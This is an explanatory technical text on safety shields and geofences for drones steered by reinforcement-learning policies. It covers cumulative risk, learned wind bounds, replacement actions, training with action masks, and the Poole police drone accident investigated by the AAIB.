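The 5% chance of a push is also an estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines risk as the highest probability of a breach across all the choices an adversary could make. In the hovering example, a designer who knew only that the chance of a push was between 3% and 8% would use 8%. The risk at n = 4 would then be 7.1%, so a shield with a 5% threshold would no longer let the drone hover there.

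#### Why small risks add up over a flight

Applying a risk threshold at every step does not limit the risk of the whole flight. The shield checks whether the drone could keep the risk low from now on, and does not count the risks already run. Suppose the delivery drone passes ten buildings, and at each one the policy can choose a short cut with a 4% chance of a breach. If the drone can fly safely after each short cut, a shield with a 5% threshold allows all ten. If the policy takes them all, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 33.5%.

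*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this problem with a small model in which action A is safe and action B is risky. The total risk over four steps stays below 10% as long as the policy takes B at most once. But the shield allows B at every step, because the risk still ahead would be low enough if the policy took only A afterwards. Banning B would solve the problem here, but in other models a shield that strict can block every action even though a safe policy exists. A shield could also track earlier risks, but the article calls this conservative and hard to compute, because a risk counts against the policy even after it has passed without harm.

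Several newer methods do keep such a record or divide up the allowance in advance. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a fallback policy to be as safe as possible. At each step, the main policy may act only if taking its action and then switching to the fallback policy would keep the probability of a breach below that step's threshold. They prove that the risk of the whole flight stays below ε if the thresholds add up to no more than ε and the fallback policy is safe enough at the start. The simplest choice is a threshold of ε/T for each step of a T-step flight. For a ten-minute flight with one check per second, a total allowance of 5% leaves about 0.008% per step, which is far stricter than the thresholds in the grid demonstration.

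*ProSh* (2025) attaches a remaining risk budget to every state. Suppose the drone has a budget of 5% and takes an action with a 2% chance of an immediate breach. Without discounting, the budget b that remains if no breach occurs must satisfy 0.02 + 0.98b = 0.05, which gives about 3.1%. The policy can use its budget on one valuable short cut instead of receiving an equal share at every step. However, *ProSh* limits the expected discounted cost, in which later breaches count for less, so a designer who wants to limit the plain probability of a breach has to allow for the discount.

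*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also extends the state with safety information and gives strict guarantees during and after learning. The method requires a finite model whose safety-relevant probabilities the designer already knows, and these are hard to obtain for a drone in a city.

### Learning the bound in flight

A drone can estimate the wind's effect by comparing its actual motion with the motion its model predicts. If x is its state, u the command and f the model without wind, the disturbance in step t is

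wₜ = xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ).

Software can predict a bound on wₜ for the next few steps from its recent values. In calm air the bound shrinks, so the shield allows the policy more actions.

#### Flights through a narrowing canyon

Hadjiloizou and colleagues used this idea in the canyon flights at KTH in Stockholm. Their Crazyflie's rotors disturbed the air, and the walls reflected the flow back at the drone, more strongly as the canyon narrowed. The program predicted the disturbance's average and standard deviation from recent states, commands and disturbances. It set the bounds at three standard deviations on either side of the average and used them to recompute the reachable sets.

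They made five flights with these learned bounds and five with fixed worst-case bounds. They divided the space into 2 cm cells, calculated the share of actions judged safe in each visited cell, and averaged these shares over the canyon region. On average, 24.99% of the policy's actions passed the check with fixed bounds, compared with 63.1% with learned bounds. Near the narrow end, the fixed bounds led to long runs of rejected actions, while the learned bounds led to only scattered replacements.

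The percentages measure the drone's freedom to act, not its safety, because a bound that was far too small would also have let more actions through. In the flights, the learned bounds followed the measured disturbance well, but the conditions were gentle. A motion capture system supplied the drone's position, and the disturbance came from air reflected by walls, not from outdoor wind. Inside the canyon, the drone's target moved forward by only 5 cm at a time, at intervals of at least ten seconds, and only after the drone had settled.

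The policy was also easier to supervise than most because it was a neural network trained to imitate a standard linear controller, the same one that took over when the shield rejected an action. A policy that had learned to take shortcuts would be a harder test of the bounds.

Disturbances can also exceed three standard deviations. If they follow a normal distribution, about one value in 370 will do so. At the 50 time steps per second used in these flights, that would be roughly one every seven seconds on each axis. One such value may not cause a breach, but the guarantee no longer covers it. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say that their method does not handle a sudden push by a person, and they suggest describing gusts in more statistical detail.

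#### Wind that changes from place to place

A bound that fits the drone's present position may be wrong a few metres further on. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, tested this in a simulated city where the wind grew stronger towards the bottom of the streets. The controller ran 40 times a second but received a wind measurement only four times a second. They compared three ways of setting the bound, over 50 flights each:

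| Wind bound | Flights with a breach | Average closest distance to the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| The wind measured at the drone's position | 96% | 1.09 |
| The measured wind, allowing for further increase | 2% | 0.78 |

With the worst-case bound, the drone often never left the safe region where it started. With the local bound, it flew down into the streets, where it could not handle the stronger wind.

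The successful method turns differences between places into changes over time. As the drone moves, it measures how fast the wind's effect is growing and assumes that this growth will continue up to a known maximum. The time left is

t = (maximum effect − present effect) / rate of increase.

If the wind now moves the drone at 3 m/s and this speed grows by 0.5 m/s every second, it will reach its maximum of 8 m/s in 10 seconds. The filter requires that the drone can reach a refuge within that time without a breach. A refuge is a region where the drone can stay safe even in the strongest wind, in this case the open sky above the buildings. For the delivery drone, it could be an area well back from the edge of the no-fly zone.

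The 2% figure comes from a safety calculation on a grid. When Tonkens and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network, which can handle more state variables, the share of flights with a breach rose to 34%. They also flew a real Crazyflie among stacked boxes. It crashed in none of the five flights with the method that allowed for further increase, and in four of five with the local bound. Software simulated the wind by adding disturbances to the position data, because the small drone could not handle real uneven gusts.

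#### Choosing among many possible winds

AL-Sunni and colleagues tested a faster form of learning in real moving air. Their filter stores many candidate models, each with a different wind force. At every step, it adds up each candidate's recent prediction errors and uses the candidate with the smallest total. On a Crazyflie, the filter compared 250,000 candidates using their errors from the last three steps. At 50 steps a second, it drops measurements after 0.06 seconds, during which a drone at 10 m/s travels 60 cm.

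A fan pushed the drone towards an obstacle as it flew past on its way to a goal. The drone stayed outside the forbidden area in all eight flights with the adaptive filter, but entered it in six out of eight with a fixed model. In a separate hover test, the drone crashed after about eight seconds with the fixed model, while the adaptive filter kept it safe for more than twice as long. A conventional controller supplied the commands, so these tests are better evidence of how the filter performs in general than of how it works with a learned policy.

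Two candidate winds may fit the last few steps equally well but have different consequences near a boundary, so relying on the best fit is not always the safest choice. The filter can instead keep every candidate whose error is within a set tolerance of the smallest error, and accept only commands that are safe for all of them. In simulation, raising the tolerance from zero to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm. If the tolerance is large enough, the filter keeps every candidate and becomes a worst-case filter again.

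AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the drone stays safe if three main conditions hold: the stored set contains a model of wind at least as dangerous as the real wind, the tolerance is large enough to keep that model, and some command satisfies all the remaining models. They chose the tolerance by experiment and set it to zero in the real flights.

#### Letting the policy use the wind estimate

A wind estimate can also help the policy avoid places where a shield would have no good options. Choi and colleagues gave a learned policy an estimate of the current wind and its uncertainty, so that it could choose a different path before the low-level controller ran out of thrust. Blowers pushed a Crazyflie drone sideways with a force of 0.2 to 0.6 times its weight. When the wind came from opposite sides in two zones, the drone reached its goal without a breach in 16 of 20 flights with the estimate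 and 11 of 20 without. When the wind came from the same side throughout, it did so in 13 of 20 flights with the estimate and 5 of 20 without.

The obstacles in these flights were virtual, and the researchers checked the recorded positions against them afterwards. An authority might check a flight against a no-fly zone in much the same way, which makes the test unusually relevant to legal boundaries. But the method gives no guarantee in advance, and even with the estimate, 11 of the 40 flights failed. The delivery drone could use such a policy to help it keep clear of restricted areas in wind, but it would still need a shield.

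### Failures near the boundary

Wind near a boundary can cause problems even before the drone breaks a rule. To recognise them afterwards, engineers need a log of the drone's position, speed and tilt, the wind estimate, the action the policy proposed and the action the drone took. Positions alone would show that the drone stayed still, but not whether the policy or the shield kept it there.

**Rapid switching** occurs when small movements repeatedly change whether the shield accepts an action. Suppose the policy in the windy cell example keeps choosing to hover, and the wind pushes the drone every other step. At n = 2, the shield allows hovering, and a push moves the drone to n = 1. There the shield makes the drone back away to n = 2. In the log, accepted and overridden hover commands alternate. On a real drone, this can mean constant tilting back and forth.

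In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the filter's share of control, λ, similarly rose and fell repeatedly as the F-16 bobbed up and down at its altitude limit. Raising λ more steeply near the limit would reduce the oscillation, but the designers wanted the pilot to keep some control. Preserving that control is less important with a learned policy, so a drone's filter could raise λ more steeply.

**Drift along the boundary** occurs when the shield removes only the part of a command that points towards the zone. If the policy commands 10 m/s at 60 degrees to a straight fence, the remaining 5 m/s parallel to the fence moves the drone 150 m along it in 30 seconds. In the log, the distance to the boundary stays nearly constant while the position along it changes steadily. This drift can take the delivery drone around the zone towards its customer, or into a corner between two zones.

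**Pinning** occurs when the policy keeps selecting the direct route and the shield keeps blocking it. If the customer is directly across the zone and the wind blows towards the zone, the drone can hover near the edge until its battery runs low. In the log, the drone's position hardly changes, the shield rejects almost every proposed action, and the drone leans steadily into the wind. An overcautious wind bound produces the same pattern of blocked actions far from any danger, so engineers should compare the bound with the measured disturbance before attributing the problem to the policy.

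The most serious entry in a log is a moment when no command satisfies the shield. In simulations by AL-Sunni and colleagues, every collision under the other adaptive filters followed such a moment near an obstacle. At those moments the software passed the original command through unchanged, leaving the drone unprotected.

### A police drone lost downwind

A drone cannot stay inside a boundary if the wind is faster than its top speed through the air. This happened to a police drone in Poole, England, on 19 November 2020. A pilot was flying it manually, without a learned policy or a shield. In *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reconstructed the flight from the drone's log.

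The forecast wind was 10.7 m/s from the north-west at the planned height of 120 m. The manufacturer's wind limit was 12 m/s, and the drone's normal top speed was about 16 m/s. The pilot sent it south-east, downwind, towards a target 500 m away. In the forecast wind, it should have been able to return at about 5 m/s over the ground.

One of the drone's two batteries lost contact 24 seconds after take-off, probably because nobody had pushed it fully into place. The software then limited the drone's tilt to about 15 degrees instead of 25. Neither the pilot nor the police force knew about this limit, which was not in the manual. Since a quadrotor tilts to fly against the wind, the limit reduced its top speed. If air resistance grows with the square of airspeed, the top speed fell from 16 m/s to about 16 × √(tan 15° / tan 25°) = 12 m/s.

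The log shows how the flight went wrong:

| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:24 | One battery loses contact |
| 0:48 | The estimated wind reaches 10 m/s, and the controller shows a warning to fly with caution |
| 1:11 | The estimated wind reaches 12 m/s, and the same warning appears |
| 2:41 | The estimated wind peaks at 17.4 m/s |
| 6:37 | The drone is 552 m away, leaning 13 degrees into the wind and drifting downwind at 3 m/s |
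| 7:00 | The automatic return starts, but the drone makes no progress |
| 8:28 | The controller loses contact at a distance of 806 m |
| 10:05 | With its battery low, the drone begins to land automatically |
| 11:17 | The descent ends after the drone has hit the wall of a house and come to rest on a balcony |

The pilot had set a maximum distance of 500 m in the app, in effect a circular keep-in fence. The wind carried the drone through it, though nobody was hurt. The pilot also tried sport mode, which normally allows a steeper tilt, but the 15-degree tilt limit applied there too.

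The entry at 6:37 clearly shows that the wind had overpowered the drone. With no command from the pilot, the drone should have hovered, but it moved backwards even while leaning into the wind. It had no wind sensor, so it estimated its airspeed from its tilt and motor speeds and compared that with its ground speed from satellite positioning. A shield could use the same estimate, but once the drone is moving backwards at maximum tilt, no horizontal command can bring it back.

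A shield for such a drone therefore needs a wind bound that depends on the drone's condition. Before take-off, engineers could compute one safe set for normal flight and a smaller one for restricted tilt. The automaton would switch to the smaller set when a battery fails. But if the drone is already too far downwind at that moment, it has no safe state to return to. To prevent this, the model has to assume that a battery can fail at any time, and the shield has to keep even a healthy drone close enough to return after a failure. In a wind above 12 m/s, the Poole drone could not have returned from any distance after the failure, so the shield should not have let it take off.

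## Choosing a replacement action and training the policy with the shield

When a shield blocks an action, the drone still needs an action for that time step. The safety game often leaves several allowed actions but does not rank them. In the basic construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield picks a safe action arbitrarily and always makes the same choice in the same situation. The delivery drone stays within its limits, but the shield may send it west whenever the policy proposes east, even though flying north would take it around the zone.

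### Six replacement actions

| Replacement | What it does well | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Keeps the drone where it is and leaves all options open | On a fixed-wing aircraft, in wind near the boundary, or when the battery is low |
| Brake | Works in any direction and needs no route | When the boundary is closer than the stopping distance |
| Nearest safe action | Changes the policy's command as little as possible | When the safe actions lie on two opposite sides |
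| Fly along the boundary | Keeps the drone moving towards its goal | In corners and narrowing gaps |
| Turn back | Returns to airspace the drone has already crossed | When the battery or the wind does not allow the return |
| Land | Ends the flight, and with it the risk of a later breach | Over water, roads, people or ground where landing is forbidden |

Hovering is popular in simulations because a drone on a grid can stop at once. At 10 m/s, the delivery drone needs 17.5 m to react and brake in still air, so its first replacement action is braking, followed by hovering. Hovering also saves little energy. In *Multi-UAV Path Planning for Wireless Data Harvesting with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bayerlein, Theile and colleagues (2020) estimate that a small quadrotor needs about 310 W to hover and only 30 W more to fly at 10 m/s. If the policy keeps proposing a blocked route and the drone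 keeps hovering, the battery therefore drains about 91% as fast as it would in flight at that speed.

A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air, so the closest it can come to hovering is flying in circles. At 20 m/s and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the circle has a radius of v²/(g tan 45°), or about 41 m. The aircraft needs a free area 82 m across, plus margins, and each lap takes 13 seconds. If it does not correct for a 5 m/s wind, it drifts 64 m per lap. Unlike a quadrotor's shield, its shield must therefore always keep enough room for a turn.

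Choosing the nearest safe action usually preserves most of the manoeuvre the policy proposed, but it works badly when the drone is heading for the middle of a zone and can pass on either side. Suppose the shield allows only turns of at least 30 degrees to the left or right. If the policy proposes 2 degrees left and then 2 degrees right, the replacement switches from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, and the drone zigzags towards the zone until the shield has to stop it. The automaton can prevent this by storing the chosen side and keeping to it for a few seconds.

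Flying along the boundary can lead the drone into a corner. The safety game ensures that the drone can avoid a breach there, but not that it can get out and reach the customer. The drone needs a route planner to do that.

A shield that turns the drone back must also account for its route home. In the earlier example, the direct route is 600 m and the detour is 900 m, so a shield that reserves only enough battery for a straight flight home will be 30 seconds of flight time short at 10 m/s.

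Landing fails if the ground below is unsuitable, so the shield needs a map of permitted landing sites and the drone needs enough battery to reach one. A drone descending from 100 m at 3 m/s takes 33 seconds to land and must hold its horizontal position against the wind throughout.

For the delivery drone, a sensible order is to try the policy's next-ranked safe action, then the nearest safe action on the side already chosen. If the battery only just covers the legal route home, the drone should turn back. If it no longer covers that route, the drone should land at the nearest permitted site. Turning back and landing must pass the same safety check as any other action, since even hovering was unsafe in the last legal cell of the windy cell example.

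### When no safe action is left

An unusually strong gust, a failed battery or a sudden airspace closure can put a drone outside its safe set, where the shield's table contains no allowed action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed fallback, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available.

When the drone is outside the safe set, the backward algorithm can help the shield choose an action if engineers store the pass in which it marked each state. A later pass means more steps before a breach, so the shield can delay the breach as long as possible by choosing the action whose worst outcome has the highest pass number. The worst case may not happen, and a few calm seconds may be enough for the drone to return to the safe set.

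If a breach is certain, the shield can still limit how far the drone goes into the zone. In the still-air example, a drone at n = 1 with speed 2 cannot stop in time. It stops in the first forbidden cell if it brakes immediately, and in the third, 10 m further in, if it keeps its speed for one more step before braking.

Engineers have to add this behaviour themselves because the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts any unmodelled event as a win and lets the shield allow every action from then on. On a real drone, this would switch the shield off just after an extreme gust that the model doesn't cover.

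Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, propose a shield that looks up forbidden actions instead of predicting the next state, so it needs no model of the drone's motion. Users list actions that are unsafe in certain situations, and the shield blocks them even after the agent has entered an unsafe state. For the delivery drone, a useful entry would be "do not accelerate further into the zone". But the list may be incomplete, and the learner then has to generalise from it, so the shield cannot replace a safety game. Their analysis also covers only deterministic environments, which excludes random gusts.

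A drone that has entered a zone can sometimes get out faster by crossing it than by turning back. Suppose a 14 m/s wind has carried a drone 10 m into a zone 100 m wide, and the drone's top speed through the air is 12 m/s. If it flies against the wind, it still drifts forwards at 2 m/s and spends another 45 seconds in the zone. If it flies with the wind, it covers the remaining 90 m in about 3.5 seconds, not counting the time to turn and accelerate. Flying with the wind is better if the airspace on the far side is open and the drone can land there, because it won't be able to fly back.

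After a recovery, the shield should return control to the policy only once the drone is well inside the safe set. Otherwise the policy may immediately repeat the action that made the recovery necessary.

### How blocking enters training

A shield placed before the policy removes forbidden actions from its choices, which is called masking. The policy network gives each action a score s, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

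p(a) = e^s(a) / Σ e^s(b), summed over all actions b.

Suppose the scores are 2 for east, 1 for north and 0 for hover. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the shield forbids east, the program sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. North rises to 73% and hover to 27%. The policy learns from the actions it took, so it is clear which action earned the reward.

When the shield replaces an action the policy proposed, the learning algorithm should assign the reward to the action the drone took. For example, if the policy proposes east, the shield substitutes north, and the step earns −1, the algorithm should record −1 for north. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends this and warns that a shield can otherwise disrupt the link between an action and its reward.

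Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the policy on a proposed action that the shield replaces. The algorithm can record a punishment for east, which teaches the policy to avoid it without the drone entering the zone. Or it can record the same −1 for east as for north. Both actions then appear equally good beside the zone, so training does not discourage the policy from proposing east. If the policy submits a ranked list, the algorithm can update several actions at once. When all three actions on a list are unsafe and the shield chooses a fourth, one step provides four updates.

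A shield can cause errors in learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares how likely an action is under the new and old policies. If the shield has influenced the choice of action, these probabilities can be wrong. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) suspect that this error caused the instability they saw when they rejected forbidden actions and drew new ones until one was allowed.

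The policy may also need the shield's state as an input. If a permission is about to expire, the shield may block an action that it allowed at the same place 20 seconds earlier, and a policy that receives only the drone's position cannot distinguish the two situations. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore include the shield's state in the policy's input. They show that algorithms guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary problem keep that guarantee with a shield, provided the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule. A plain fence doesn't require this extra input, because the drone's own state determines what is allowed.

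### From hovering to planning the return

A series of studies by Mirco Theile, Harald Bayerlein and others shows the effect of making a shield cover more and more of the rules. All are simulations without wind, and in most of them a drone has to photograph target areas, stay out of no-fly zones and land before its battery runs out.

*UAV Coverage Path Planning under Varying Power Constraints using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2020) used a simple safety controller that rejected moves into no-fly zones and landings outside the landing areas. After a rejected action, the drone stayed where it was, used up one of its 25 to 75 moves and received a penalty. The controller did not help it find its way back. Across all starting positions and battery levels on three maps, the policies landed safely in 98.3% to 99.8% of cases. The remaining flights ran out of battery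 in the air. Theile and colleagues expected that a real controller would have to take over and fly the drone to the nearest landing area.

Bayerlein and colleagues used the same idea for drones that collect data from ground sensors. Whenever a move would end in a forbidden cell, the controller replaced it with hovering and the policy received a penalty. They explain that the controller could not enforce a timely return because it could not plan a path, so they instead gave the policy a large penalty for failing to land.

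#### Four masks

The 2023 study, *Learning to Recharge* by Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, put the missing planning into a mask. The drone could now land, recharge and continue until it had covered every target. For each cell, a program computed the number of steps D needed to reach a landing area and land, going around no-fly zones. A move was allowed only if

D(next cell) ≤ b − 1,

where b is the number of steps left in the battery. Suppose the drone has seven steps left and is five moves from a landing area, so D = 6. Moving one cell farther away would raise D to 7 with only six steps left, so the mask blocks it. Moving closer lowers D to 5, which is allowed.

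This "invariant" mask gives the same result as a safety game without wind. Theile and colleagues compared it with three weaker settings, training three policies in each for 120 million steps:

| Mask | What it blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Two policies stayed on the ground, and one flew out and did not return |
| Valid | Impossible actions, such as taking off while already flying | No completed tasks, with crashes in 10–20% of attempts throughout training |
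| Immediate | Also moves into a no-fly zone | About 90–95% of tasks completed by the end, with crashes in the rest |
| Invariant | Also moves after which the battery would not last until landing | No violations, and the policies learned the task very early |

The immediate mask already kept the drone out of every no-fly zone. The drone still crashed because the mask did not account for the battery needed to return. It could therefore enter dangerous states, such as having ten steps of battery left when the nearest landing site was twelve steps away.

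The study also shows how penalties can make crashing the better choice. The penalty was 5 points for a violation and 0.02 for each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted step penalties for even an endless flight total at most 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 points, so crashing is worse. With a factor of 0.999, they total up to 20 points, and a policy that cannot yet finish its task does better by crashing early. Theile and colleagues saw this effect when they raised the discount factor during training, so they kept it at 0.99 for the comparison. The invariant mask removed the problem by making crashing impossible.

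#### Safe but stuck

A policy with the invariant mask could still fail to finish its task. In one case, the drone flew back and forth until the mask forced it to return and recharge. It was then in exactly the same state as before, so it repeated the flight. Theile and colleagues gave the policy a map of its recent positions, in which older entries gradually faded. When policies always took their top-rated action, this raised the share of completed tasks on familiar maps from 95.5% to 98.9%. On a difficult new map, where policies chose actions at random according to the probabilities they assigned, the share rose from 9.3% to 27.5%.

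On maps they had trained on, specialised policies with both the mask and the position history needed 24–31% fewer steps than a rule of always flying to the nearest uncovered target within reach. A strict shield can therefore allow efficient flying. But the simulated battery lost exactly one unit per step. In a headwind, the return could take twice as long, so D would have to allow for the strongest wind in the model.

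#### Aircraft that cannot stop

A mask requires a finite list of actions, but a fixed-wing aircraft can fly infinitely many curved paths. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (2023) proposed training two networks in turn. The first learns to generate every permitted action with equal probability, independently of the task. The second learns to choose the best of these actions for the task. If the task changes but the limits stay the same, engineers can reuse the first network.

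Theile and colleagues tested this method, called action mapping, in the 2024 study. One test used a robot arm, which can always stop. Replacing every forbidden movement with standing still prevented all collisions, but the policy struggled to learn at first, probably because the program replaced most of its proposals. Choosing the nearest permitted movement worked much better. Action mapping worked slightly better than that, and combining it with standing still as a last resort worked best.

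The other test used an aircraft that flew at constant speed among 30 obstacles and could not stop. The program checked 64 points along each proposed curve. The curve had to be at least 2.5 times as long as the stretch the aircraft would fly before choosing again, so a permitted curve always left some room to continue. Policies that drew new actions until one passed still ended every attempt with a violation. Replacing a proposed curve with the nearest permitted one pushed the aircraft around obstacles and improved the results. With action mapping, performance rose a second time after 5 to 10 million steps. Theile and colleagues attribute this to the policy starting to include obstacles in its own plans.

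Action mapping also helps with the choice between left and right. The curves on the two sides of an obstacle form separate groups, and a search for the nearest permitted curve may switch between them. The first network places both groups next to each other in its input, so the second network can easily compare them while it learns. However, the first network is also learned and sometimes produces a forbidden curve, so the method gives no strict guarantee.

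*Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Theile, Zapata Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an aircraft flying at 20 m/s among 20 no-fly zones, on maps up to 2 km across. The policy chose a new curve every five seconds. The aircraft needed 165 W in level flight and 221 W in its tightest turn, so the policy also had an incentive to fly smoothly. Training began on small maps and moved to larger ones as the policy succeeded more often.

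If a curve broke a rule, the simulation returned the aircraft to its previous position and counted the energy of the tightest turn as used. This prevented the policy from gaining anything by crossing a zone, but a real aircraft cannot undo five seconds of flight. The study also assumed that the autopilot followed every curve perfectly. To fly this policy near a real boundary, engineers would have to add a shield with a replacement manoeuvre, such as a circle that the aircraft always keeps enough room to fly.

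### When a shield speeds up learning

The masks in the 2023 study made learning faster as well as safer. Alshiekh and colleagues had earlier found similar results in smaller experiments. In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In a 15 × 9 grid, it had to avoid another moving robot. Each shield took two seconds or less to build, and the shielded robots tended to learn faster.

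In other tests, a simulated car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without. A water-tank controller reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield forced a submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, but did not change the score.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows a larger benefit with a delivery drone on a grid. A second drone shares the airspace, and in the shield's model that drone is actively trying to cause a collision. The policy controls only the delivery drone and receives a reward for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a small penalty per step. Averaged over five runs, the policies with and without a shield eventually earned similar rewards. The shielded policy never collided and learned the task much faster, because the shield handled the hardest part, avoiding the other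 drone.

This may explain why Seaquest showed no such gain. A shield saves training time when avoiding violations is a large part of what the policy has to learn. A single fixed no-fly zone is easier to avoid than a hostile drone, so a shield would probably save less time there. A shield can also slow learning. According to the article, exploring unsafe states may help an agent understand its task, and a very restrictive shield can keep it from finding good solutions.

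For their high-speed flights, Zhang and colleagues used the barrier-function filter only in deployment, not in training. In a forest, the real drone averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 m and reached 7.5 m/s. Indoors, they flew each of four obstacle courses ten times at each target speed. At 7 m/s, all flights succeeded on the two easiest courses, nine out of ten on the next and eight out of ten on the hardest.

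These flights show that a learned policy and a filter can work together at realistic delivery speeds, though they tested visible obstacles rather than legal boundaries. In simulations with moving obstacles, the system succeeded in 64 of 100 flights. It failed mainly when obstacles approached from outside the camera's view, which wouldn't be a problem for a mapped no-fly zone because its location is known without the camera.

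### Does the policy learn the limit or lean on the shield?

A policy trained with a shield may learn to stay clear of a boundary, or it may learn to fly at the boundary and rely on the shield to intervene. Which it learns depends partly on how engineers assign rewards. If a blocked action earns the same reward as its replacement, the policy loses no reward by relying on the shield. With masking, the policy never tries the forbidden action, so it never experiences the consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield stays on after training.

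Punishing the policy for blocked proposals discourages them, but it can make the policy too cautious. In the 15 × 9 grid, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no punishment found the best route. Robots that were punished or proposed only one action learned worse routes.

The clearest example of dependence is the drone that flew back and forth until its mask forced it to return. It had not learned when to go home because the mask always sent it back in time. The second improvement in the 2024 aircraft test is evidence against such dependence, because the policy apparently learned to plan around obstacles even though another network was already steering it away from most of them.

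One way to investigate is to remove the shield after training. Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with and without the filter in 400 simulated flights at each speed:

| Target speed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

The lower success rates without the filter show how many mistakes it corrected, rather than learned dependence, because the policy had never trained with it. The filter helped most at 7 m/s and least at 3 m/s. Zhang and colleagues suggest that at low speed its corrections are large compared with the policy's commands and can cancel the drone's forward motion, so the drone sometimes gets stuck and the flight fails.

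To measure dependence on the shield, engineers would have to train two policies under the same conditions, except that only one has the shield on, and then fly both without it in a simulator. If the policy trained with the shield entered the zone in 30% of flights and the other in 10%, the difference of 20 percentage points would measure how much the first relied on the shield. Engineers should also count how often the shield intervenes in normal operation. A rate that stays high after training suggests that the policy still relies on the shield to keep it from crossing the boundary.

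For the delivery drone, a reasonable compromise is to train with the shield on, credit each reward to the action the drone actually performed, and add a small penalty whenever the shield blocks a proposed action. Engineers can reduce the penalty if the drone starts making unnecessary detours. Some simulated training flights without the shield would let the policy learn safely from the consequences of crossing the boundary.

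Relying on the shield makes a policy riskier even if the shield never fails. The drone will spend more time at the edge of the safe set, where a gust only slightly stronger than the wind bound can push it out. Staying farther from the edge gives it a few more metres in which to recover.

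## Comparing the shield with the geofence already on the drone

If the shield fails, or a gust pushes the drone out of its safe set, the drone's own geofence may still stop it. The open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot both include one. An ordinary geofence compares the drone's position with a map and responds when the drone is outside the permitted area. It doesn't examine the policy's actions.

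### How a geofence works

A geofence repeatedly compares the drone's position, usually from a satellite receiver, with zones from a database throughout the flight. If the drone is inside a forbidden zone or outside a permitted one, the software carries out a preset response, such as issuing a warning or landing the drone.

The drone is inside a circular zone if its distance from the centre is less than the radius. For a polygon, Vagal and colleagues explain that the software draws a line from the drone's position and counts the edges the line crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd. Suppose a no-fly zone is U-shaped, with two arms pointing north, and the line runs due east. If the drone is in the gap between the arms, the line crosses both sides of the eastern arm, which makes two crossings, so the drone is outside. If the drone is in the western arm, the line also crosses that arm's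 eastern side, which makes three crossings, so the drone is inside.

To count the crossings, the software tests each edge in turn. If the drone is at (x, y), with x measured eastwards and y northwards, the line crosses the edge from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) if one end is north of the drone, the other is not, and

x₁ + (y − y₁)(x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁) > x.

For a drone at (40, 20) and an edge from (100, 0) to (120, 80), the left side is 105, so this edge counts. The test takes little computing, but it doesn't account for the drone's speed or direction. A drone hovering 5 m outside the zone gets the same result as one flying towards the zone at 10 m/s.

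The geofence check is also only as current as the position it uses. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (Azeem, Tareen and Ullah, 2026) ran the check on a ground station instead of on the drone and found a total delay of 1,033 ms, in which a drone moving at 10 m/s flies 10.3 m. The position sensor updated only once a second and accounted for 1,000 ms of the delay. The serial connection added 18 ms, the Wi-Fi link 12 ms and the boundary check 3 ms. With a sensor that updated ten times a second, the total delay would be about 133 ms, or 1.3 m of flight.

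### The fences in PX4 and ArduPilot

PX4's *Geofence* describes two kinds of fence. One is a cylinder around the home position, with a maximum radius and height. The other is a plan made of circles and polygons, each of which the drone must stay inside or outside. Both apply in all flight modes, so they also cover flights in which a learned policy supplies the commands. PX4 rejects a plan that excludes the home position. During a flight, it also rejects a plan that the drone would breach immediately.

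The operator chooses the response in advance. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the drone can do nothing, send a warning, hold its position, return, land or terminate the flight. Termination turns off all controllers and can release a parachute. If several failsafes trigger at once, PX4 carries out the most severe response.

The drone's existing geofence responds only after the drone has crossed it. If the operator draws the fence exactly on the edge of the no-fly zone, the delivery drone stops 17.5 m inside the zone, because it travels 5 m during its half-second delay and another 12.5 m while braking.

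PX4's development version therefore adds a contingency geofence, a second line at a chosen distance before the main one. The drone might hold its position at the contingency line and terminate the flight only if it still crosses the main line. PX4 recommends a distance of at least v²/2a for multirotors, with extra room for tailwind, position error and delays, but it does not check whether the distance the operator chooses is sufficient. The feature is off by default. It works only horizontally, so it triggers no early response near a ceiling. PX4's release notes list the feature among the changes made since version 1.18, the current stable release.

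#### An earlier attempt at prediction

PX4 has also tried to predict breaches. Its *Release 1.12* introduced a fence that responded if the drone's current trajectory would cross the boundary. An older version of PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* page labels this setting experimental, and the current version of the page no longer lists it.

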